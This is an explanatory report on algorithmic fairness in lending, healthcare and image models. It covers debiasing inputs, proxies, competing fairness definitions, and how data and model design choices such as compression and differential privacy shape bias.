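# Fairness through representation and the case for debiasing a model's inputs

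## What it means to correct a model's inputs

Banks, employers and courts use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or parole. Each model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases, which reflect how institutions treated people at the time. The field of algorithmic fairness studies the resulting differences between groups and has produced many remedies. Some correct the model's inputs, which means engineers change the data, or the description of each person that the model receives, before fitting a decision rule. Researchers call this debiasing the data or, when the description changes, learning a fair representation.

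Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Learning Fair Representations* that systems trained on historical data "will naturally inherit the past biases". They therefore proposed correcting the description of each person once, so that any later model could use the corrected version.

### A lending example

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The inputs, X, are what the bank knows when someone applies: income, debts, length of credit history and postcode. The recorded outcome, Y, is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. The sensitive attribute, S, is the trait that defines the groups being compared for fairness, such as race, sex or age. Here its values are A and B. The decision, Ŷ, is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal.

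| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Repaid | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |
| Live in the north of the city | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) |
| Live in the south of the city | 100 (20%) | 400 (80%) |

The share of a group with the positive outcome is its base rate, so the base rates here are 60% and 40%.

The recorded outcome is less reliable than it looks. Many papers call Y the "true outcome", but as Kilbertus (2021) points out in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, "true" means only that somebody measured it, not that it is fair. The outcome also depends on how it is defined. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and counted a person as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any one account during the next 18 to 24 months. At a common cutoff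 for prime-rate loans, 18% of people defaulted in that sense, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%. Most lending records are also incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, as Chouldechova and Roth (2018) note in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*. The example avoids this problem by assuming that the bank lent to all 1,000.

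A representation, Z, is a transformed description of a person that the model receives in place of the raw inputs. The function that produces it is an encoder. An encoder can be very plain. Length of credit history helps to predict repayment, but it also gives away age, since nobody aged 25 has a thirty-year history. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, suggests that a lender could trim the figure, so that it no longer reveals age and still tells the lender something about the borrower. Other encoders are neural networks that turn the whole application into a list of numbers with no everyday meaning. In either case the process has two steps, which Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, write as a chain:

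X → Z → Ŷ

The encoder performs the first step, and a downstream classifier, which is any model later trained on the representation to make a decision, performs the second. A model with no correction is the case where the encoder passes X through unchanged.

### Why deleting the group column fails

The most obvious correction is to delete the sensitive attribute, S, and train on the rest. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. It fails when another input is a proxy, meaning that it indirectly reveals S.

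In the example, postcode is a proxy for group. 400 of the 500 people in the north belong to group A, and 400 of the 500 in the south belong to group B. Guessing "A" for the north and "B" for the south is therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A rule that approves everyone in the north and no one in the south approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, even though it doesn't use the group column.

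A bank with no wish to discriminate could easily end up with that rule. Suppose that within each group people repay at the same rate wherever they live, so postcode itself doesn't affect repayment. Then 280 of the 500 northerners repaid (56%) and 220 of the 500 southerners (44%). If the bank deletes S and uses only postcode to approve whoever is more likely than not to repay, it approves the north and refuses the south. If it had kept S, the same policy would have approved all of A and none of B. Deleting S therefore narrows the approval gap between A and B from 100 percentage points to 60, which is still larger than the 20-point gap in repayment.

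Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this discrimination by redundant encoding, and treat redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods, as its best-known form. They warn that group membership may be encoded across months or years of someone's online activity rather than in a single field, without anyone involved being aware of it. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting a field from his own profile would not have hidden this.

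According to Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, lenders usually look for proxies using a mixture of judgement and ad hoc statistics, then remove the inputs they flag and lose some accuracy. An average measure such as correlation can miss an input that reveals little about most people but a great deal about a few. Sharma therefore looks for the range of values in which group membership is most concentrated. But a fixed cutoff on that concentration would treat groups unequally. Suppose a lender flags any range in which at least 95% of people belong to the group. For a group that makes up half the population, a value must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members to reach the cutoff. For a group that makes up 3%, it must be about 614 times as common, so the lender would miss nearly all proxies for small minorities. Sharma instead sets a fixed cutoff on this ratio. In the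 lending example the ratio is 4, since a member of group B is four times as likely as a member of A to live in the south.

Most of the evidence, though not all, is against unawareness. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a test on synthetic loan data, models without the sensitive attribute did better than models with explicit fairness corrections. The paper cautions that real lending data may contain stronger proxies than its synthetic data did. This matters because deleting the sensitive column does hide a person's group when nothing else in the data reveals it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, still judges unawareness generally insufficient, and gives geographic location as its example of a proxy.

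Ignoring group membership can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) gives an example where the same input means different things in two groups. A bank that knows each applicant's group can tell good borrowers from bad. If it doesn't know the group, it can't separate them well enough to justify the risk of lending, so it lends to nobody, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off.

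American law distinguishes disparate treatment, the use of a sensitive attribute to reach a decision, from disparate impact, a neutral-looking process with unequal results. Federal enforcement against disparate impact has receded. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*), and civil rights and community groups sued in October over cuts to the main fair-lending regulation (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Banks generally may not collect sensitive attributes, except where mortgage applicants volunteer them, according to *Black Loans Matter* (2020). Regulators have instead published guidance on estimating race and ethnicity from census data.

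To correct a model's inputs, an engineer must know or estimate the sensitive attribute S in order to find out which inputs reveal it. Zemel and colleagues assume access to S. Sharma's method needs it when fitting the correction but not when assessing a new applicant, and Sharma notes that using estimates of S makes proxies look weaker than they are.

### Four definitions of fairness

Whether a correction works depends on what it should achieve, and there are several incompatible answers.

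Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The usual measure of failure is the absolute difference between the two approval rates. For the rule that approves only the north, this is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Some authors instead use the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, which is 25% here, based on a legal rule of thumb that it should be at least 80%.

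Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, it ignores who gets the loans within each group. The bank could approve 200 people in A who will all repay and 200 people in B picked at random, about 120 of whom will not. The approval rates match, but group B acquires a record of bad debts that may count against it next time. This can happen without malice if the bank has too little data on B to choose well. Second, parity can rule out a perfect prediction. A bank that approved exactly the people who will repay would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, violating parity.

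Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares like with like by outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this means that people who repay have the same chance of approval in both groups (equal true positive rates). For y = 0, it means the same for people who do not repay (equal false positive rates). The perfect prediction meets both conditions. If repayment within each group is unrelated to postcode, as above, the north-only rule fails because it approves 80% of the reliable borrowers in A and 20% of those in B. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only the y = 1 condition.

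Accuracy parity requires the model to be wrong equally often in each group. The north-only rule satisfies this definition exactly, which shows how much the definitions can differ. It makes 220 mistakes among the 500 members of each group, an error rate of 44%. But in group A, 160 of the mistakes are loans to people who will not repay, while in group B, 160 are refusals of people who would have repaid.

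All of these are averages over groups, and Chouldechova and Roth stress that averages promise nothing to any particular person. Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues introduced, does. It requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Let d(x, x′) be a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of lending, and let M(x) be the probabilities of approval and refusal that the bank assigns to applicant x. Then for every pair,

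D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With only two possible decisions, one choice for D is just the difference in the chance of approval. Take two applicants with the same income and debts who live on opposite sides of the line between north and south, and suppose their distance is 0.05. Their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. Under the north-only rule they differ by a hundred.

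Somebody has to choose d, the measure of how alike two applicants are, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Chouldechova and Roth go further and say that defining it would seem to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem first.

The group definitions also cannot always distinguish a proxy from a legitimate input. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with something that merely marks the group, such as a distant ancestor's profession. In the other, the most accurate score is wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would object more to the first score. But the two worlds can produce identical statistics for outcome, group and score, so no test on those statistics can tell them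 apart. Deciding whether to correct an input as a proxy or keep it as a legitimate reason therefore takes knowledge from outside the data. Lenders already make such judgements. Sharma notes that the industry accepts credit scores even though they clearly differ between demographic groups.

### Where to intervene

Researchers usually sort remedies by the stage at which they act, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard division into pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

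Pre-processing adjusts the data before training and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. The bank might give some past records more weight, resample the records so that the groups are better balanced, or replace X with a representation Z that hides S.

In-processing changes the training. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the data, with no fairness term. The bank could add one, such as a penalty that grows with the difference in approval rates, and accept a few more errors in exchange for a smaller difference.

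Post-processing adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model. To bring the north-only rule to 50% approval in both groups, the bank could cancel 150 of its 400 approvals in A at random and approve 150 of the 400 applicants it refused in B. Hardt and colleagues take this approach, deriving the best adjustment for equalized odds from only the model's scores and group membership. The drawback is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, which is the information that unawareness removes.

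In practice, pre-processing is the most popular stage. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined GitHub projects that used fairness tools and found that 37.9% used pre-processing and 17.2% used post-processing. Projects on credit approval used all three stages, so their developers evidently did not think they had to choose only one.

Pre-processing could produce a corrected representation for many users. By contrast, a training penalty covers one model and an adjustment of decisions covers one set of decisions, so the next model needs its own. The party that prepares the representation also need not be the party that makes the decisions, a division of labour that Dwork and colleagues had already proposed. Chouldechova and Roth put the hope most strongly, writing that other parties could in principle use such data "without any risk of disparate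 outcomes". The question for the rest of this report is whether correcting the inputs removes unfairness from every later use of them.

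## How a model learns bias from its training data

The case for correcting a model's inputs rests on the premise that biased records produce a biased model, often shortened to "bias in, bias out." Fazelpour and Danks (2021) explain in *Algorithmic bias* that almost every learning method produces a model that partly mirrors the statistics of past cases, so it usually mirrors their biases as well.

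Bias can be defined neutrally as a systematic deviation from some standard, so a model can meet one standard while violating another. For example, a model that closely matches its data has little statistical bias, but it may still be morally biased if the data describe how an unjust institution behaved.

### Why training keeps an unfair association

In ordinary training, the computer starts with a rough rule and measures how far the rule's predictions are from the recorded outcomes. It then adjusts the weight on each input to reduce the error, and repeats. An input that helps reduce the error gains influence over the decision, and the procedure does not test why it helps.

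In the lending example, exactly half of the bank's 1,000 past applicants repaid. If the bank knew nothing else about them, it could only make the same prediction for everyone, and it would be wrong 500 times. If it knows their postcodes, it can predict that northerners repay and southerners don't, which is wrong 440 times. The trained model therefore uses postcode, even though postcode has no effect on repayment within either group. The reduction of 60 mistakes comes entirely from postcode's correlation with group membership. If the bank also supplies the group column, S, the best rule makes 400 mistakes with or without postcode.

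Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, state this as a formal assumption. A properly trained model relies on a set of inputs that contains everything useful for predicting Y, and ignores any input that adds nothing to that set. The assumption describes an ideal model with unlimited data, and a real model trained on few records may also learn coincidental patterns.

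The association may also exist only in the records. At a hypothetical second bank, 60% of each group repays, but staff enter 100 of group B's 300 repayments as defaults, perhaps because they apply the late-payment rules more strictly to B. Its files show 300 repayments in A and 200 in B, like the first bank's. If the false entries fall evenly across postcodes, the two sets of records are identical, and training produces the same model from both. Testing the model on fresh records wouldn't expose the problem, since those records would contain the same kind of false entries.

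### How the data become biased

Fazelpour and Danks separate biases in the world from biases in how people measure it. Their running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If racism at the university holds back minority students, accurate records will show them succeeding less often than otherwise similar students. A model fitted to those records will then predict lower chances of success for future minority students. Better measurement can't fix this, because the records are already accurate.

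Measurement also causes problems, for example when an organisation records its past decisions as outcomes. An employer that trains a hiring model on the people its managers chose teaches it to predict the managers' choices, including any prejudice in them. The same is true of supervisors' ratings. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), whose main study appears below, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues give policing as another example. Models trained on recorded crime predict where police found crime, which partly depends on whom the police were watching.

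A second problem arises when a model is trained to predict a poor substitute for the outcome of interest. Success and health can't be measured directly, so somebody must choose a measurable substitute, such as first-year grades for student success. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year that later fade, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades.

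Unequal labelling occurs when the substitute is reasonable but people apply it differently to different groups, as at the second bank. Fazelpour and Danks point out that this can create a disparity where none existed. Two students may perform equally well but receive different assessments, and if the university acts on those assessments, it creates a real difference between the students.

Finally, some groups may be missing from the data or rare in it. A university that hands out surveys at its counselling service will learn little about students who never go there. It also has no grades for the applicants it rejected.

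A group's rarity in the training data matters because ordinary training minimises average error. Suppose 95% of a bank's records come from group A and 5% from group B, and two rules are available. The first is wrong for 10% of A and 40% of B, while the second is wrong for 12% of each. Training would select the first rule because its average error is 11.5%, compared with 12% for the second.

| | Error in A | Error in B | Average error, 95% A and 5% B | Average error, half A and half B |
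|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 10% | 40% | 11.5% | 25% |
| Second rule | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Training on the lopsided data produces the first rule, which works badly for B, while training on balanced data produces the second. The only difference is the mix of people in the data. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker objects that design choices also affect how a model treats rare cases.

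### A causal definition of a biased dataset

Jones and colleagues offer a more exact test of whether a dataset will lead a model to use group membership. The test separates the factors that the outcome depends on from those that only indicate group membership.

Let T be the true condition, such as whether a patient has a disease. Nobody observes T directly. The recorded outcome, Y, is a diagnosis that may be wrong. The inputs contain two kinds of features: X_T, which the condition causes, and X_S, which the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_T might be the pixels that show the lesion and X_S the colour of the surrounding skin. The dataset is unbiased if

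P(Y | X_T) = P(Y | X_T, X_S)

Once a model has the task-related features, the group-related features add nothing to its prediction of Y. If skin colour doesn't help predict the diagnosis after the model has accounted for the lesion, ordinary training doesn't push the model to use skin colour.

Jones and colleagues derive three basic ways in which a dataset can depart from this condition.

**Presentation.** The same condition looks different in the two groups:

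P(X_T | T, S = A) ≠ P(X_T | T, S = B)

Doctors may diagnose a disease later in one sex, so it looks more severe on those patients' chest X-rays. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes hospitals in different places that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of an illness.

**Prevalence.** The condition is more common in one group:

P(T | S = A) ≠ P(T | S = B)

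A chest X-ray dataset may contain a higher proportion of ill men than ill women. The reason could be physiology, the age of the patients or past inequality in access to care.

**Annotation.** People or software label the same condition differently:

P(Y | T, S = A) ≠ P(Y | T, S = B)

Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports less accurately in some languages than in others.

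A made-up example shows how each departure makes the patient's sex useful to a model. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have a lung disease, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. The table gives the chance that a patient's record shows the disease, first with no bias and then with one change at a time.

| | Men with a shadow | Women with a shadow | Men with no shadow | Women with no shadow |
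|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 67% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Presentation: only 40% of ill women have a shadow | 67% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Prevalence: only 5% of women are ill | 67% | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Annotation: a quarter of ill women have records that say they are healthy | 67% | 50% | 5% | 4% |

In the first row, the model needs only the shadow to predict what was recorded. In the other three rows, its predictions are more accurate if it can also infer the patient's sex from the X-ray, so it will learn to use sex during training.

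The table also shows why the cause matters. A woman with a shadow has a 50% chance of a recorded diagnosis under both the presentation and the annotation departures. That matches the true rate of illness among these women in the presentation case, but in the annotation case two thirds of them are ill, so the model underestimates their risk. Jones and Glocker call the general problem "no fair lunch". Opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well, so every method of measuring or reducing bias assumes something about causes that the data cannot confirm.

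The definition doesn't determine whether a departure from it is unfair. A disease may be more common in one sex for biological reasons, and a model that ignored this would make worse diagnoses, so Jones and colleagues leave the judgement to experts in the field. The definition also doesn't account for how rare a group is. A dataset with 990 members of A and 10 of B is unbiased by this definition as long as the task-related features mean the same thing in both groups, even though 10 people may be too few to learn from.

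### Disparities in finished systems

Two of the most famous examples of biased data come from systems that researchers or journalists could examine only from the outside. Both are consistent with "bias in, bias out", but nobody tested this by changing the data.

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon began building software in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The developers trained 500 models on CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. According to five people familiar with the project, the system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore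 the offending terms but couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, which is again the problem of proxies. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

This is weak evidence about the cause. The sources were anonymous, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The article also doesn't specify which outcome the models predicted. A shortage of women among past applicants wouldn't explain the bias by itself, because if Amazon had hired men and women at equal rates, the word "women's" wouldn't have helped to predict who got hired. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and the sources said that Amazon shut it down when its results were close to random.

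In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) give much better evidence of a disparity. They tested three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. Dark-skinned people made up only 20.4% of the subjects in one existing test set and 13.8% in another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

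Unrepresentative training data are a plausible cause of these unequal errors. The skewed test sets make this explanation more plausible, because a developer who relied on them might never have noticed the problem. Many people cite the figures as proof, but Buolamwini and Gebru audited finished products and did not retrain them on different faces. They also note that default camera settings, which suit lighter skin and can leave darker faces poorly exposed, may contribute to the errors.

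### Experiments that changed the data

To show that the data cause a disparity, researchers need to change only the data and see whether the disparity changes. Obermeyer and colleagues did this for an algorithm that American health systems were already using.

The algorithm selected patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year. The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

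At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, which matters because a count of diagnoses could miss illness in people who see doctors less often. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

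The algorithm's bias came from the outcome it predicted, Y, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Race was not an input. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year because they received less of it. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, and to mistrust and discrimination within medicine. Jones and colleagues' term for this is an annotation disparity, because two equally ill patients received different values of Y.

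The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, in the same way and again without race. Only the outcome differed.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs among the highest-risk 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

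Changing the outcome the model was trained to predict nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Since nothing else changed, the choice of outcome must have caused the difference. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the programme is meant to find them.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

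Doctors had done little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

This case partly supports the argument for debiasing data, since it confirms that a fault in the records can produce a large disparity and that repairing the fault can remove most of that disparity. It also complicates the argument, because the fault was in the outcome, Y, and a representation changes the inputs, X. A model whose inputs hid race perfectly would still predict cost if the outcome stayed the same. Obermeyer and colleagues write that a technique for removing the correlation between inputs and race was unnecessary here.

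Jones and Glocker did the opposite, adding a bias to see its effect. They used eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a sensitive attribute, covering chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the back of the eye. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as healthy, to imitate a group whose illness doctors tend to miss. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original labels, then tested them all against the original labels.

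They expected the damage to depend on how easily a model could tell the groups apart. A prediction for an image X is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, S = A) P(S = A | X) + P(Y | X, S = B) P(S = B | X)

In the annotation row of the lung disease example, a model that can recognise a woman's X-ray will learn the false 50% for women with a shadow. If it can't tell men from women, it will give everyone with a shadow about 58%, halfway between the 50% for women and the 67% for men. The correct labels for men then partly offset the false ones for women, which makes the model more accurate for women and less accurate for men.

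Jones and Glocker measured how recognisable the groups were by training classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute from the images. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.642 for sex in images of the eye to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

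Mislabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in any combination with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the groups became easier to recognise, while the other group was mostly unharmed. Within each dataset, the models differed only in their labels, so this is good evidence that false labels cause the harm. The role of recognisability is less certain because all six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays and all five below were skin or eye images, so another difference between the image types could explain part of the pattern.

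In the more recent *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) changed which patients a model learned from. They developed a measure of how much data a model needs to learn about a group. To calculate it, they train a small network to compress and reconstruct examples from the group and track how quickly its errors fall as the sample grows. Developers can use the measure to decide whether to collect equal numbers from each group or concentrate on one.

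The researchers started with 1,024 chest X-rays, half from Black and half from White patients, and used the measure to decide how to assemble a training set of 30,000. They compared the resulting models with models trained on data collected without this guidance. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, the performance gap between Black and White patients shrank for all nine diagnostic findings, by between 29% and 96.5%. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients.

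A smaller gap didn't always mean better diagnosis. The 29% reduction was for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The AUC for that condition fell in both groups, from 0.67 to 0.63 in one and from 0.65 to 0.61 in the other.

Gulamali and colleagues also reduced the racial gap in predictions of death by up to 80%, using a large American health survey. They both included more data from Black participants and predicted death within five years instead of one, so the improvement reflects a different prediction task as well as a different sample.

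The researchers repeated the X-ray experiment with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate type of image model, and the largest gaps barely changed. The gap in AUC fell from 7.4 percentage points to 7.0 for pneumothorax, where air escapes around the lung, and from 5.3 to about 5 for consolidation. It stayed at 3.6 for an enlarged central chest area because the measure indicated no change to the mix of patients. The effect of a data change on the disparity therefore depended on which model the researchers trained.

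## Bias that comes from the design of the model

The X-ray experiment by Gulamali and colleagues suggests that models with different designs can treat groups differently even when trained on the same records. A change to the data that helped one type of network barely helped another. Researchers disagree about how much of the unfairness comes from the model itself.

In June 2020, after a tool that sharpens blurry photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He predicted that the same system, trained on photographs from Senegal, would make everyone look African. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts the exchange and describes LeCun's view as popular among AI researchers. His prediction may well be right about the direction of the errors, but the design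 of the tool could still affect how often it makes them.

Anyone who trains a model has to choose its structure, its measure of error and many smaller settings. Sara Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that these choices affect fairness as well as accuracy, even if the developer never considers fairness. Two models can have almost the same average error but make their mistakes on different people, and ordinary training doesn't favour the fairer one.

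She compares a model to a house built from a fixed supply of bricks, where a bigger living room leaves fewer for the other rooms. If a developer also wants the model to be small or to protect privacy, it has to do worse at something else, usually accuracy on rare cases. When those cases belong mostly to one group, the design choice makes the model less fair to that group.

Hooker also points out that to repair a dataset, a developer must know in advance which attributes matter and have labels for them and for all their proxies. This is rarely possible with large collections of images, text or video, so improving the model's design may be easier than improving the data. She describes the overall harm as a product of both the data and the design, and doesn't tell developers to ignore the data.

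### Compression

Companies compress models to run them on phones and other small devices. Pruning deletes the weights closest to zero and quantization stores each weight with less numerical precision, but neither changes the training data.

Hooker's main evidence on compression comes from her earlier paper with Moorosi and colleagues, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020). The researchers trained an image network to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. When the researchers pruned 95% of the weights, accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the model wrongly called people blond rose by 49.5% among men, compared with 6.3% among women. The researchers concluded that compression preserves average performance by giving up performance on rare cases.

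The 49.5% increase is relative and looks less dramatic beside the underlying rates. The post-pruning figures in this table are calculated from the original rates and the relative changes the researchers reported.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people called blond | 4.1% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Blond people missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
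| All mistakes | 7.2% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

False positives among men rose by about half a percentage point. Missed blonds increased more among women, and total mistakes rose by about a quarter in both groups. Before compression, the model missed nearly two thirds of blond men, so most of those misses had another cause.

The results for age support Hooker's argument better. Before pruning, the error rates for older and younger men were almost equal, at 2.5% and 2.3%. Pruning raised the rate for older men by 49% and the rate for younger men by only 8%. The training images stayed the same, so pruning, a design choice, must have caused this gap.

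More recent studies have looked for similar effects in language models. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compressed each of ten models in five ways and compared their answers before and after on 13 tests of social bias. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall score did not change significantly. Within a single model, bias could worsen by as much as 18.6% for some groups and improve by 14.1% for others, so the average hid both changes.

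Most of the answers that changed were ones the model had been uncertain about. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, rounding its weights slightly can reverse their order. Highly uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and when the researchers made models less certain before compression, more answers changed.

Quantization doesn't change bias in a consistent direction. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more stereotyping and unfairness after quantization but less toxic language. Hua and colleagues found that bias was about equally likely to rise or fall, and that the effects on particular groups varied unpredictably between model families. These results confirm that design can change bias while the data stay fixed, but they don't support the stronger claim that compression systematically harms the same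 rare groups.

An apparent reduction in bias can also be misleading. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) tested compressed versions of small open models, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3, on questions where a stereotype might suggest the wrong answer. One question describes a Hispanic truck driver with an exclusive credit card and an African truck driver who pays with food assistance, then asks who had the exclusive card. Before compression, one model chose the African driver. After compression, it answered that nobody could tell, which is less biased but still wrong.

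Of the 50 compressed versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the originals, and 20 of those 26 also declined more questions that they should have answered. The results also depended on wording. Compression changed the rate of biased answers in the same direction across five phrasings of the same task in only 14 of the 50 cases.

### Privacy-preserving training

Hooker's second example is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect a model. This limit makes it harder for someone with access to the model to learn who was in the training data. It can conflict with fairness because a model may need to rely heavily on individual records to learn about a rare group.

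Training normally proceeds in small batches. For each example i in a batch, the computer calculates a gradient, g_i, which is the change to the weights that would reduce the error on that example. The private version limits the length of each gradient to a fixed bound, C, and then adds random noise:

update = (1/b) × [Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise]

Here b is the number of examples in the batch and ‖g_i‖ is the length of the gradient. If C is 1, a gradient of length 3 keeps a third of its influence and a gradient of length 12 keeps a twelfth. Rare examples tend to have longer gradients because the model hasn't yet learned them, so the limit reduces their influence most, and the noise can then obscure what remains.

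Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, so a typical batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s. An ordinary model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, while the differentially private model recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Longer training didn't close the gap. Accuracy on 8s was 93% when they only limited the gradients and also when they only added noise, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

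Private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in Standard American English. These results are harder to interpret than those for the digits. The 29,500 lighter-skinned faces came from one collection and the 500 darker-skinned faces from another, so the groups may have differed in more than skin colour and number. In a test on wildlife photographs, both the private and the ordinary model did well on reptiles even though reptiles were fairly rare, which suggests that a small group loses less accuracy if it is easy to recognise.

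Better methods of private training may avoid the problem. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describe a way to adapt large image models privately without losing much accuracy. The differences between groups in these models were no larger than in non-private models with similar accuracy. Much of the earlier harm may have come from the loss of accuracy, which mainly affected the hardest cases.

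### The length of training

A developer must also decide when to stop training. Hooker argues that stopping early hurts rare groups because models learn common patterns first. She relies on *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (2020), in which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues measured how typical each image in a dataset is. They trained thousands of models on random portions of the data and recorded how often models that had never seen a given image labelled it correctly. An ordinary chair scores high because the data contain many similar chairs, while a throne made of swords scores low.

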